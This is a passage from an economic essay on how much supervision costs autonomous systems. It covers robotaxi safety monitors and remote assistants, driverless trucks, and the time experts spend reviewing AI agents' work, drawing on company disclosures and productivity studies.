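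*Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (iTech Post, 2026) reported an expansion of the service in June. By early September, most of Tesla's robotaxis outside the San Francisco Bay Area ran without monitors, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Tesla was by then operating unsupervised in six cities in Texas and Florida. In the Bay Area, California's permit rules still required a monitor in each car.

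| Date | Cars | Total miles without a monitor | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 to 12, all with monitors | None | Press reports |
| March 2026 | One at a time without a monitor in Austin | Not published | Electrek |
| July 2026 | Not published | 380,000 | Tesla |
| 3 September 2026 | Not published | Over 1 million | Tesla |
| 30 September 2026 | Not published | Nearly 2 million | Tesla |
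| 2 December 2026 | Over 1,300 in all cities | 10 million or fewer | Robotaxi Tracker (cars), Tesla (miles) |

All the mileage totals come from Tesla, and from July onward they cover every city where it runs without monitors. The end-of-September figure is from its quarterly results, as reported by 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* for the Chinese news service Tencent. The count of cars comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that relies on public data and riders' sightings. Its mileage charts aren't an independent check, because the project takes the mileage from the companies' own reports, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

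Tesla's latest total, 10 million "autonomous" miles announced on 2 December, is also the least clear. Kothari points out that the company did not say whether it included supervised rides or testing. To reach 10 million without monitors, the fleet would have had to average about 890,000 miles a week from the start of October. Lambert puts its best week up to 18 October at 558,000. Mileage was growing fast enough to make the higher average possible, but the total may well include supervised miles.

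Fleet size is also uncertain. Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, counted 1,107 of them on the state register in late November, but riders had logged only 518. Tesla had registered 285 on 26 November alone, so many were probably still waiting to enter service.

In Austin, Tesla reported 438,000 miles without a monitor on board in the week ending 18 October, 30% more than the week before. Waymo had averaged about 406,000 miles a week there in the spring. Nationwide, Waymo was still driving about seven times as far as Tesla.

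Tesla paid for monitors in its robotaxis but got little visible safety from them. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counted 14 crash reports over an estimated 800,000 miles up to February. Human drivers have a police-recorded crash about every 500,000 miles, or about every 200,000 miles by Electrek's estimate if unrecorded crashes are included. The comparison is rough because the mileage is an estimate and Tesla blacks out its crash descriptions, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault. No one can know how many more crashes there would have been without the monitors.

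### Why supervision is cheap in a trial

At a wage of $25 an hour and an average speed of 15 miles an hour, safety drivers for the 438,000 miles in Tesla's October week would have cost about $730,000, or $38 million over a year. Tesla could have afforded to keep them for years. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it had $28 billion in revenue and spent $2.76 billion on research and development.

The sum is larger for Waymo, which drove 50.7 million miles without a driver in the second quarter of 2026. Safety drivers for those miles would have cost about $85 million on the same assumptions. Musk's pay package targets include a million robotaxis in operation. If each drove 100 miles a day, safety drivers would cost about $61 billion a year.

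Supervision costs as much per mile in a trial as in a mass service. A company can afford it for a small fleet that it runs to learn, but a large supervised fleet would lose money on every ride. This supports Wentworth's argument about where the value lies, but it also means that a rich company is under little pressure to remove its supervisors early until it wants to expand.

### The driver who brought the car

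Comparing a driverless taxi with a taxi company's car leaves out the fact that most Uber and Lyft drivers own their cars and choose their own hours. A company that replaces these drivers loses their labor, their cars and a very flexible way of supplying both.

Fares already had to cover the cost of the car, so it is not a new cost to the system as a whole. In the Austin figures, costs other than the driver's pay are $0.32 per passenger-kilometer, and a ride-hailing driver covers most of these out of what the app pays them. A robotaxi company pays them directly and needs the money in advance. The added cost comes from the time the cars spend idle.

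Demand for rides peaks at rush hour, on weekend nights and in bad weather. Uber and Lyft raise prices at those times, which brings out more drivers. When demand falls, the drivers go home and cost the companies nothing. Truslow and Higgins point out that a robotaxi fleet has a fixed size, so its owner must either turn customers away at the peak or own cars that sit idle for much of the day.

Suppose a robotaxi costs $100,000 and lasts five years, which is about $55 a day whether or not it moves. Energy and repairs are left out because a car with a human driver needs them too. If the robotaxi drives 200 miles a day, it costs 27 cents a mile. A robotaxi that the company keeps only for the busiest two hours drives perhaps 30 miles a day and costs $1.83 a mile, more than the $1.67 a mile that a human driver would cost at $25 an hour. The first cars in a fleet therefore save a great deal of money,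 but those that work only at the peak may save none.

Ride counts suggest that idle time is a real cost. In mid-2025 Waymo provided 14,448 rides a day in San Francisco with about 800 cars, or around 18 rides per car. Uber drivers in California averaged 15 rides a day and Lyft drivers 17, in four or five hours of work. So a car that could work almost around the clock completed hardly more rides than a part-time driver. The comparison is inexact because the data on human drivers cover September 2019 to August 2020, including the first months of the pandemic, and Waymo's cars were counted two months after its rides. In Austin, where customers order Waymo's cars through Uber, about 100 cars provided 36 rides each a day.

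Truslow and Higgins conclude that the best arrangement is a shared network in which robotaxis serve steady demand and human drivers cover the peaks. They expect this arrangement to last and want policymakers to protect it. Lyft, which runs a network of human drivers and would benefit from such a policy, funded their paper with a grant, although the Eno Center says it kept editorial control. But the economic reasoning doesn't depend on Lyft's interests. It comes from a model by Lian and van Ryzin, in which driverless cars don't fully replace human drivers in most plausible cases, even when their total cost is lower, because driverless cars have to stay busy to compete.

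Waiting times are consistent with this. In February 2026, riders in Austin waited about 30% longer for a Waymo than for one of Uber's human drivers, and about 120% longer for a Tesla. Both fleets were still small and growing, so the longer waits may reflect a temporary shortage of cars rather than a lasting feature of fixed fleets.

Companies may lose another part of the saving to competition. UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren’t Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* describes Auyon Siddiq and Terry Taylor's model of two rival ride-hailing companies. Once a company has paid for a fleet of driverless cars, it wants to fill them, so it cuts fares and its rival has to follow. If the cars are expensive and competition for riders is strong, fares can fall by more than the companies save on drivers, leaving both with lower profits. Riders generally gain, so removing the driver may create a lot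 of value even if the company that does it keeps little.

### Trucks

Freight companies faced the question earlier with platooning, in which two or more trucks drive close together, linked by radio so that the ones behind brake when the leader does. The short gap reduces air resistance and saves fuel. Every cab still had a driver in the systems that truck makers tested on American highways.

In January 2019 Daimler Trucks announced that it was reassessing platooning after several years of tests in the United States. Even in perfect conditions, the trucks had saved less fuel than the company expected, and they lost some of those savings whenever the platoon broke up and the trucks had to accelerate to close the gap. Daimler saw no business case for its customers on long American routes, at least with new trucks that were already aerodynamic.

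With a driver in every cab, the financial case for platooning rested on fuel savings alone. If fuel is a quarter of the cost of running a truck and a platoon saves 4% of that fuel, the owner saves 1% of the total cost. If the driver is 40% of the cost, removing the driver from one truck in a pair would save 20% of the combined cost of both trucks. All these percentages are illustrative.

Daimler drew much the same conclusion. In the same announcement, it committed about €500 million to driverless trucks (Level 4) and said it would skip Level 3, which still needs a driver, because the benefit to truck owners would not justify the technology's cost. This is good evidence for Wentworth's argument because a manufacturer was deciding how to spend its own money, a year before Wentworth's essay appeared. But it concerns long-distance freight, where owners buy trucks purely to make money, whereas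 private motorists may pay for comfort.

The American company Aurora began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which had built the trucks and was concerned about prototype parts in them. Aurora maintained that its system did all the driving and that the observer was not necessary for safety, but the observer's wages were the same as if the truck had needed one.

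Wages cost less per mile for trucks than for taxis because trucks go faster. An observer paid $25 an hour costs 42 cents a mile at 60 miles an hour, a quarter of the figure for a city taxi. The time lost while the driver rests may matter more than wages. US rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off. A 1,000-mile trip takes about 15 hours of driving at 65 miles an hour, so a driver working alone needs about 25 hours, including 10 with the truck parked. Without that stop, the same truck could make about 65% more trips, leaving aside loading and refueling.

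An observer has to rest too. The company can park the truck while the observer sleeps, which loses the extra trips, or change observers along the way, which keeps the truck moving but still means paying full wages. It can gain the extra trips and save the wages only when the cab is empty. In February 2026 Aurora announced a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, which it said its trucks could cover in around 15 hours. It planned to start running without observers that spring, using trucks from another manufacturer, International.

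A taxi company that removes its drivers saves less than their wages, because it has to own cars that stand idle when demand is low. A long-distance trucking company already owns trucks that stand idle while their drivers sleep, so removing the drivers can save it more than their wages.

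## How many driverless vehicles can one person look after?

A company that takes the driver out of a taxi still has to find someone to do the rest of the driver's work. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, traced where that work goes by taking 11 rides in a commercial robotaxi service and interviewing 13 experts on how these services run. Besides driving, a taxi driver cleans and refuels the car, answers passengers' questions and deals with the police after a crash. In a robotaxi service, technicians clean, charge and start up the cars, mechanics repair them and their sensors, and field agents go to cars in trouble. "Tele-assistants" work remotely, talking to passengers and helping cars when the software can't determine what to do.

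Only the tele-assistants do anything like supervising, so only they count when working out how many vehicles one person can look after. The other staff affect the total cost of a ride.

### What happens when a car asks for help

A driverless vehicle requests human help when its software can't resolve a situation alone. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving truck reaching an unusual road closure. Waymo's cars also send requests when they could continue safely but a second opinion would help, which Waymo (2024) compares to phoning a friend. The car may stop or keep driving while it waits for a response.

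At Waymo, a car's request for help goes to a pool of agents, and the system picks a free agent who has passed a test on that type of question. The agent sees the view from the car's cameras and laser sensors. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is clean, while others involve drawing a path around an obstacle. The car compares the answer with what its sensors now show and may reject it. In one Waymo example, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. The agent then returns to the pool. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, the exchange takes seconds on average, and in the vast majority of cases the car finds its own answer before the agent replies.

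In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes the vehicle over a mobile network, so any delay is dangerous. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to those abroad. In 250 milliseconds, a car going 30 miles an hour travels 11 feet. It would travel that far before a remote driver saw a pedestrian step out, and about as far again before the command to brake reached it. An agent who only suggests a path can tolerate this delay because the car does its own braking. Changing Lanes, a newsletter on transport, reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide do use remote driving.

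Either way, an operator deals with one vehicle at a time, as *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) states. One person can cover many vehicles only because most of them need no help at any given moment. Even a remote driver can cover many vehicles if they step in only when a car is stuck, though each session probably takes longer. If every vehicle had its own operator, the company would save money only by hiring where wages are lower, as *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* points out.

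### Waymo's 70 agents

In February 2026 Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time. It had 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per agent, and they were providing over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week.

Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, which comes to at most 1.8 minutes per ride, or 10.6 seconds per mile. The time spent helping must be shorter, since agents also wait for requests. At $25 an hour, they would cost $294,000 a week, or about 7 cents a mile. A safety driver on the same wage costs $1.67 a mile at 15 miles an hour. Waymo's actual wage bill may be lower because about half its agents work in the Philippines, but the 7 cents excludes trainers, team leaders and offices.

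The figure of 43 vehicles per agent overstates how many moving cars each agent looks after, because the 3,000 vehicles include cars that are charging, parked or being cleaned. At an average of 15 miles an hour, driving four million miles a week would keep about 1,590 cars moving at any moment, or 23 per agent. At 20 miles an hour, it would be 17 per agent, which still saves Waymo about 94% of the driving labor by the ratio formula given earlier.

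These ratios describe an ordinary week. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, but some stopped first to request confirmation from a remote agent. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars had to wait, according to a Waymo statement reproduced by Stanford CIS, a center for internet law. Some robotaxis also blocked others, so agents may need to free them in the right order, which is hard if they handle each car as a separate request. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if the staff can't keep up.

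Waymo's fleet may have outgrown these figures. By September 2026 the company was operating in 13 metropolitan areas, but it was still not publishing exact fleet sizes, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Waymo released its figures in response to Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies on 3 February 2026. The companies replied between 17 February and 26 March. The table summarizes their letters.

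| Company | What remote staff do | Can they drive the vehicle? | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give trucks information or advice | No | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest maneuvers or approve ones the vehicle proposes | No | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | No | United States |
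| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, nudge it forward or back, reboot its systems | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths | No, apart from the 2 mph tool described below | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and give guidance on request | No | United States |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows remote driving. Its staff can take control only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo can make a stopped car move forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a lane on a fast road, but says it has never done so outside training.

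The companies also assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questions this. It cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. So remote advice can cause a violation even when the car steers itself.

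None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene. Several called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility added that companies measure it in different ways. Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much Waymo's cars depend on people. Suppose its agents are busy half the time. If a request takes 20 seconds, a car sends one about every 4 miles, or two or three times per ride. If it takes two minutes, a car sends one about every 23 miles, or less than once every two rides. Both are consistent with 70 agents. But in thelower-request case the cars handle most of the long tail themselves, while in the other they leave much of it to people who happen to answer quickly, and the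 ratio of cars to agents could get much worse in a harder city.

An estimate of how many operators are needed can be badly wrong if it assumes the wrong rate at which vehicles need help. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* estimated a national staff of 19,072 operators by assuming that each vehicle would need five minutes of help every 397 hours, which is how often the software in Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. At that rate, one operator who was always busy could serve 4,764 vehicles. Each Waymo agent has about 23 moving cars, so the national estimate is probably far too low. Cars seem to need help much more often than the software in test cars used to disengage.

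Waymo objects that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. That is a fair point about requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that too. It said only that requests per mile had fallen "materially." Motional said that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. That drop shows that its cars have improved at one task, but not how often they still need help.

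### Cruise's 1.5 workers per car

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the only case where outsiders got figures for both total staff and remote help. In November 2023, soon after California suspended its driverless service, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles.

David Rosenthal used these numbers in *Robotaxi Economics* (DSHR's Blog, 2023) to argue that robotaxis lose money. An Uber driver makes about $144 in an eight-hour day after expenses. Rosenthal put the cost of a robotaxi at $90 a day, and 1.5 workers at the driver's rate add $216. The robotaxi therefore costs $306 a day to replace $144 of labor, a loss of $162.

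Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars were getting remote help only 2% to 4% of the time. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, the company added that a session occurred every four to five miles and that it typically had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, each session would have lasted roughly 20 to 50 seconds.

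The two staffing figures can both be true if the *Times* counted everyone who supported the fleet. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so one assistant on duty per 15 to 20 cars means employing 0.21 to 0.28 assistants per car. More than 1.2 of the *Times*'s 1.5 workers per car would then have been doing something else. Rosenthal blames the expense mainly on remote "drivers," who were probably a small part of it. The comparison also depends on the car working no longer than one driver's day. If it could work 16 hours a day, it would replace $288 of labor and lose only $18. Rosenthal doubts that it could, because demand is low for much of the day.

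Vogt saw little money in reducing remote help any further. When asked whether remote human oversight could ever be removed, Vogt answered "Why?", according to The Drive's *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says*. If the pay is the same, one assistant per 15 to 20 cars costs 5% to 7% as much as a driver in each car, so further reductions would save little.

The accident that led to Cruise's suspension also shows that remote staff can't always prevent harm. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then ran over her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to Fortune (2024), agents in an Arizona control room monitored the fleet 24 hours a day and heard of the collision within seconds, but this didn't prevent the dragging. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken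 the crash for a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

### Cleaning, charging and rescue

In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) included the whole frontline staff in their cost estimates. They observed robotaxi services, interviewed 27 experts on operations and regulation, and itemized the costs of a robotaxi and a traditional taxi. Labor remains a large cost for the robotaxi, but its total operating cost is lower than the taxi's.

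They estimate that a shift from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by between 57% and 76%, so each worker in the new service would replace about two to four in the old one. That is a much smaller saving than you would expect from 43 vehicles per remote agent. The remaining jobs also tend to pay better, so the wage bill would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of jobs.

Kaplan and colleagues found that costs are very sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number is low, but that companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly. The ratio formula shows the same pattern. At $25 an hour and 15 miles an hour, going from one vehicle per worker to five saves $1.33 a mile, while going from 20 to 40 saves only 4 cents. At these higher ratios, how much each car is driven matters more, and the study found that annual mileage and the share of time in use most influence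 whether robotaxis can compete.

Cleaning and charging could easily take as much labor as remote assistance. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars needs half an hour of a technician's time a day, that is 10,500 hours a week, compared with 11,760 for the remote agents. The half hour is a guess, but Waymo told Markey that its agents are a relatively small part of the staff supporting its fleet. Some of this work may also be automated. One expert in the 2023 study described companies considering cars that drive themselves to the charger and through the car wash.

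Rescuing stuck cars is harder to do cheaply because someone has to be nearby. Waymo tells customers that if a car can't continue, a roadside team will arrive within a few minutes and drive them to their destination. To keep that promise, it needs teams spread across each city, even when few cars are out.

Sometimes police and other first responders do this work instead. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer drove a Waymo car out of the way during an emergency in Austin. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents with stuck vehicles and finds that many needed first responders to contact remote assistance or switch off the self-driving system by hand. The company doesn't pay for that time, so its staffing figures understate the labor its cars need.

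Most of these workers do jobs other than supervision, such as cleaning and charging the cars. A car that never needed advice would still need that work. Their wages reduce what a company gains from removing the driver, but the company would still have to pay most of them if it closed its control room.

### Narrowing the argument

If supervision means any human involvement, Waymo's cars are still supervised, and Wentworth's argument is wrong about them. At $25 an hour, a safety driver costs $1.67 a mile and a shared pool of agents costs about 7 cents. Replacing the driver with the pool therefore saves about $1.60 a mile, which is nearly all the possible savings on driving labor, even though the service still depends on people every day.

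The argument still holds for a safety driver or a remote operator assigned to a single car. But a car that can request help doesn't have to master the long tail before it is worth much, though Wentworth's essay can give the opposite impression. It can leave many strange cases to people, provided that it recognizes them and stays safe until someone replies. That is still difficult, as the Cruise accident shows, but it is easier than solving every case alone.

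Whether one person can look after several vehicles depends in practice on what happens when that person doesn't respond. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe when a request for help gets no reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. If a truck can do that, its assistant can also help other trucks. A safety driver can't be shared this way, because the vehicle may crash if the driver doesn't respond.

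## How much of an AI agent's savings goes into checking its work?

An AI agent usually produces something that can wait, such as a report or a change to a program, so its supervisor doesn't have to stand by. But someone still has to read the result and redo it if it is bad. According to figures OpenAI researchers published in 2025, checking and redoing work used up nearly nine-tenths of the time that GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in their test, could have saved an expert.

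### GPT-5's advantage before and after review

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 220 tasks based on the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, such as producing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the AI and a human professional.

An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task (H), while GPT-5 took about 4.5 (M). Reviewing the AI's work took an expert 109 minutes (R). The graders preferred GPT-5's version to the human one in 39% of cases (w). If an expert reviews every output and does the task over whenever the AI's version isn't good enough, the expected time per task is

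M + R + (1 − w)H.

That comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Without checking, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as an expert, but an expert who used it and checked its work was only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone.

The expert can also keep rejecting bad outputs and asking the AI for another until one is good. Each attempt takes M + R, and getting a good output takes 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 this is 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast as working alone.

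The cost figures use the same formulas, with wages and AI charges in place of minutes. An expert's work on a task cost $361, a review $86 and GPT-5 less than a dollar. The table shows how many times faster or cheaper each model made the work.

| Model | Outputs preferred to the expert's | Speed, no review | Cost, no review | Speed, review and redo | Cost, review and redo | Speed, review and retry | Cost, review and retry |
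|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 5,172x | 0.87x | 0.90x | 0.46x | 0.53x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1,265x | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.06x | 1.22x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 480x | 1.08x | 1.13x | 1.28x | 1.47x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 474x | 1.12x | 1.18x | 1.39x | 1.63x |

Figures below 1 are losses, so an expert would have done better without GPT-4o. The AI saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, or about 28%, so o4-mini, at 29.1%, barely broke even.

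Experts lose more of GPT-5's time savings to redoing bad work than to reviewing it. If no one checked its work, GPT-5 would save an expert about 400 minutes per task. Reviewing takes 109 of those minutes (27%) and redoing takes 246 (62%), which leaves a saving of 44 minutes (11%).

The estimate may understate the time the AI saves, because work that loses a comparison may still be usable. When other experts re-examined the losing outputs, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. An expert who redid only those would redo at most 18% of tasks and would work at least 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5 as alone. The 109 minutes may also be too long, since the graders were ranking two or more pieces of work on a task they hadn't seen before.

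Other omissions make the AI look better. Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the cost of catastrophic mistakes or the time it takes to write the request. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs were for catastrophic mistakes. Every task came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut these to 42% of their length.

Models have improved a great deal since then. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reports on this progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and adds that it is getting harder to measure. If review still takes 109 minutes, better models change the calculation as follows.

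| Outputs good enough to use | Minutes per task | Speed compared with an expert alone | Review's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12x | 30% |
| 60% | 275 | 1.47x | 40% |
| 80% | 194 | 2.1x | 56% |
| 95% | 134 | 3.0x | 82% |
| 100% | 114 | 3.6x | 96% |

As models improve, the expert spends less time redoing the model's work, and review takes up nearly all the time that remains. Even a flawless model would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would not know it was flawless and would keep checking. Ending the review would make the expert 90 times as fast, but would save only 109 more of the 404 minutes the task takes without the model. Nearly all of the other 295 minutes would already be saved. A company with three to four vehicles per supervisor would save a similar share of its drivers' time.

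### Programmers with and without AI

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated their savings from averages and did not observe anyone doing a job with the AI's help. METR observed this in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial included 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude models from early 2025.

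The tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Checking explains only part of the slowdown. The researchers labeled screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds and found that programmers with access to AI spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, review and cleanup take about 11 of those 119 minutes, so the task would take longer with AI even without them. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of their prompting and reading was for code they threw away.

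METR's later results suggest a speedup rather than a slowdown. In August 2025 it began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges include zero, from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning group and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new one.

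METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Many programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, the kind on which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have deterred more people. It now thinks AI was probably speeding up these programmers by early 2026, but it can't say by how much.

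Some programmers in METR's second trial couldn't say how long a task had taken them, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. This spoils the measurement, but being able to do other work, which a safety driver in a self-driving car can't do, is a large part of the benefit to an employer.

### When output doubles and review doesn't

Neither trial could show what happens when a whole company produces more code than its staff can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the product.

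Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month gives an estimate that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, which accounts for only part of the increase. The extra output doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

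The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It coped by reviewing less thoroughly and handing much of the review work to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Of every 100 pull requests before the change, 11 had no human review and 39 had one with comments. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, of which about 99 had no human review and 65 had one with comments. The number of commented reviews rose only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved about twice as many without comment. Each reviewer apparently had a fixed amount of careful attention to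 give, and the rest of the added pull requests went without it.

Even so, the share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. This suggests that much of the old human review had been unnecessary, or that AI reviewers did it well enough. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, because they miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues say only that they found no sudden drop in quality. The company was also an unusually favorable place for AI, with many new code repositories and no limit on what developers could spend on AI. In the older repositories, the gain was small and may have been due to chance.

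A wider sample shows a weaker form of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, both before and after coding agents appeared. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For contributors the study classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before the agents, to below 30%. Part of the difference between this group and the 80% rate therefore predates coding agents.

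More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software, and He and colleagues did not measure the value of the extra code or put a monetary value on removing human review. But they could see the reviews, and they show that human review fell behind and that the company allowed it, so a firm can evidently double the number of changes it accepts without doubling its careful reading.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

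OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers, who can use its agents with few of the limits that customers face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

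The GDPval formula shows how much that spread in success rates matters. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes one hour, and the researcher does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. Ignoring the agent's own running time, the researcher's average time falls from 180 minutes to 98 at a 79% success rate, and to 157 at 46%. At 25%, the average is 195 minutes, which is 15 minutes longer than working without the agent. A company would therefore save a lot of time by using supervised agents for some jobs and lose time by using the same models for others.

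Researchers often step in to fix a task instead of starting again. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI estimates success with an AI classifier that reads the sessions, and it excludes those with uncertain outcomes, so this figure is approximate. A short correction during a six-hour task preserves most of the saving, provided the researcher doesn't have to watch for when it is needed.

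Agents at this level are no longer almost free. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users' bills had reached as much as $23,000 a day. In GDPval, by contrast, GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task and the review cost $86.

For a heavy user, the AI may cost more than the person. Suppose a researcher costs $1,600 a day and uses $2,400 of AI (both invented figures). Together they cost $4,000, so the researcher has to get 2.5 times as much done with the agents as without them for the agents to pay for themselves. Removing the researcher would save at most 40% of the total, even if the researcher did nothing but supervise. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, so its real bill is smaller. Other firms pay something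 like list price, and for them Wentworth's argument gets weaker as the agents' costs grow, because the supervisor becomes a smaller part of the possible savings.

### Cheap work and slow checking

Those bills reflect how much AI the researchers use. The price of any given piece of AI work has been falling, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, models what happens when it falls faster than the price of checking. In their model, the cost of automating a task drops exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result hardly drops because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps widening.

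A reviewed GPT-5 output cost $86.76, of which $86 was the expert's time, so making the AI free would have cut the cost by less than 1%. Only faster or less frequent checking could cut it much further.

Catalini and colleagues sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying it. Where a task is cheap to automate and people can afford to verify it, AI can take over safely. They see danger where automation is cheap but verification costs too much, because a firm may then find it profitable to use the output unchecked. The firm keeps the gain, while other people bear some of the harm from hidden faults. The model also explains why the first AI products to sell were chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds.

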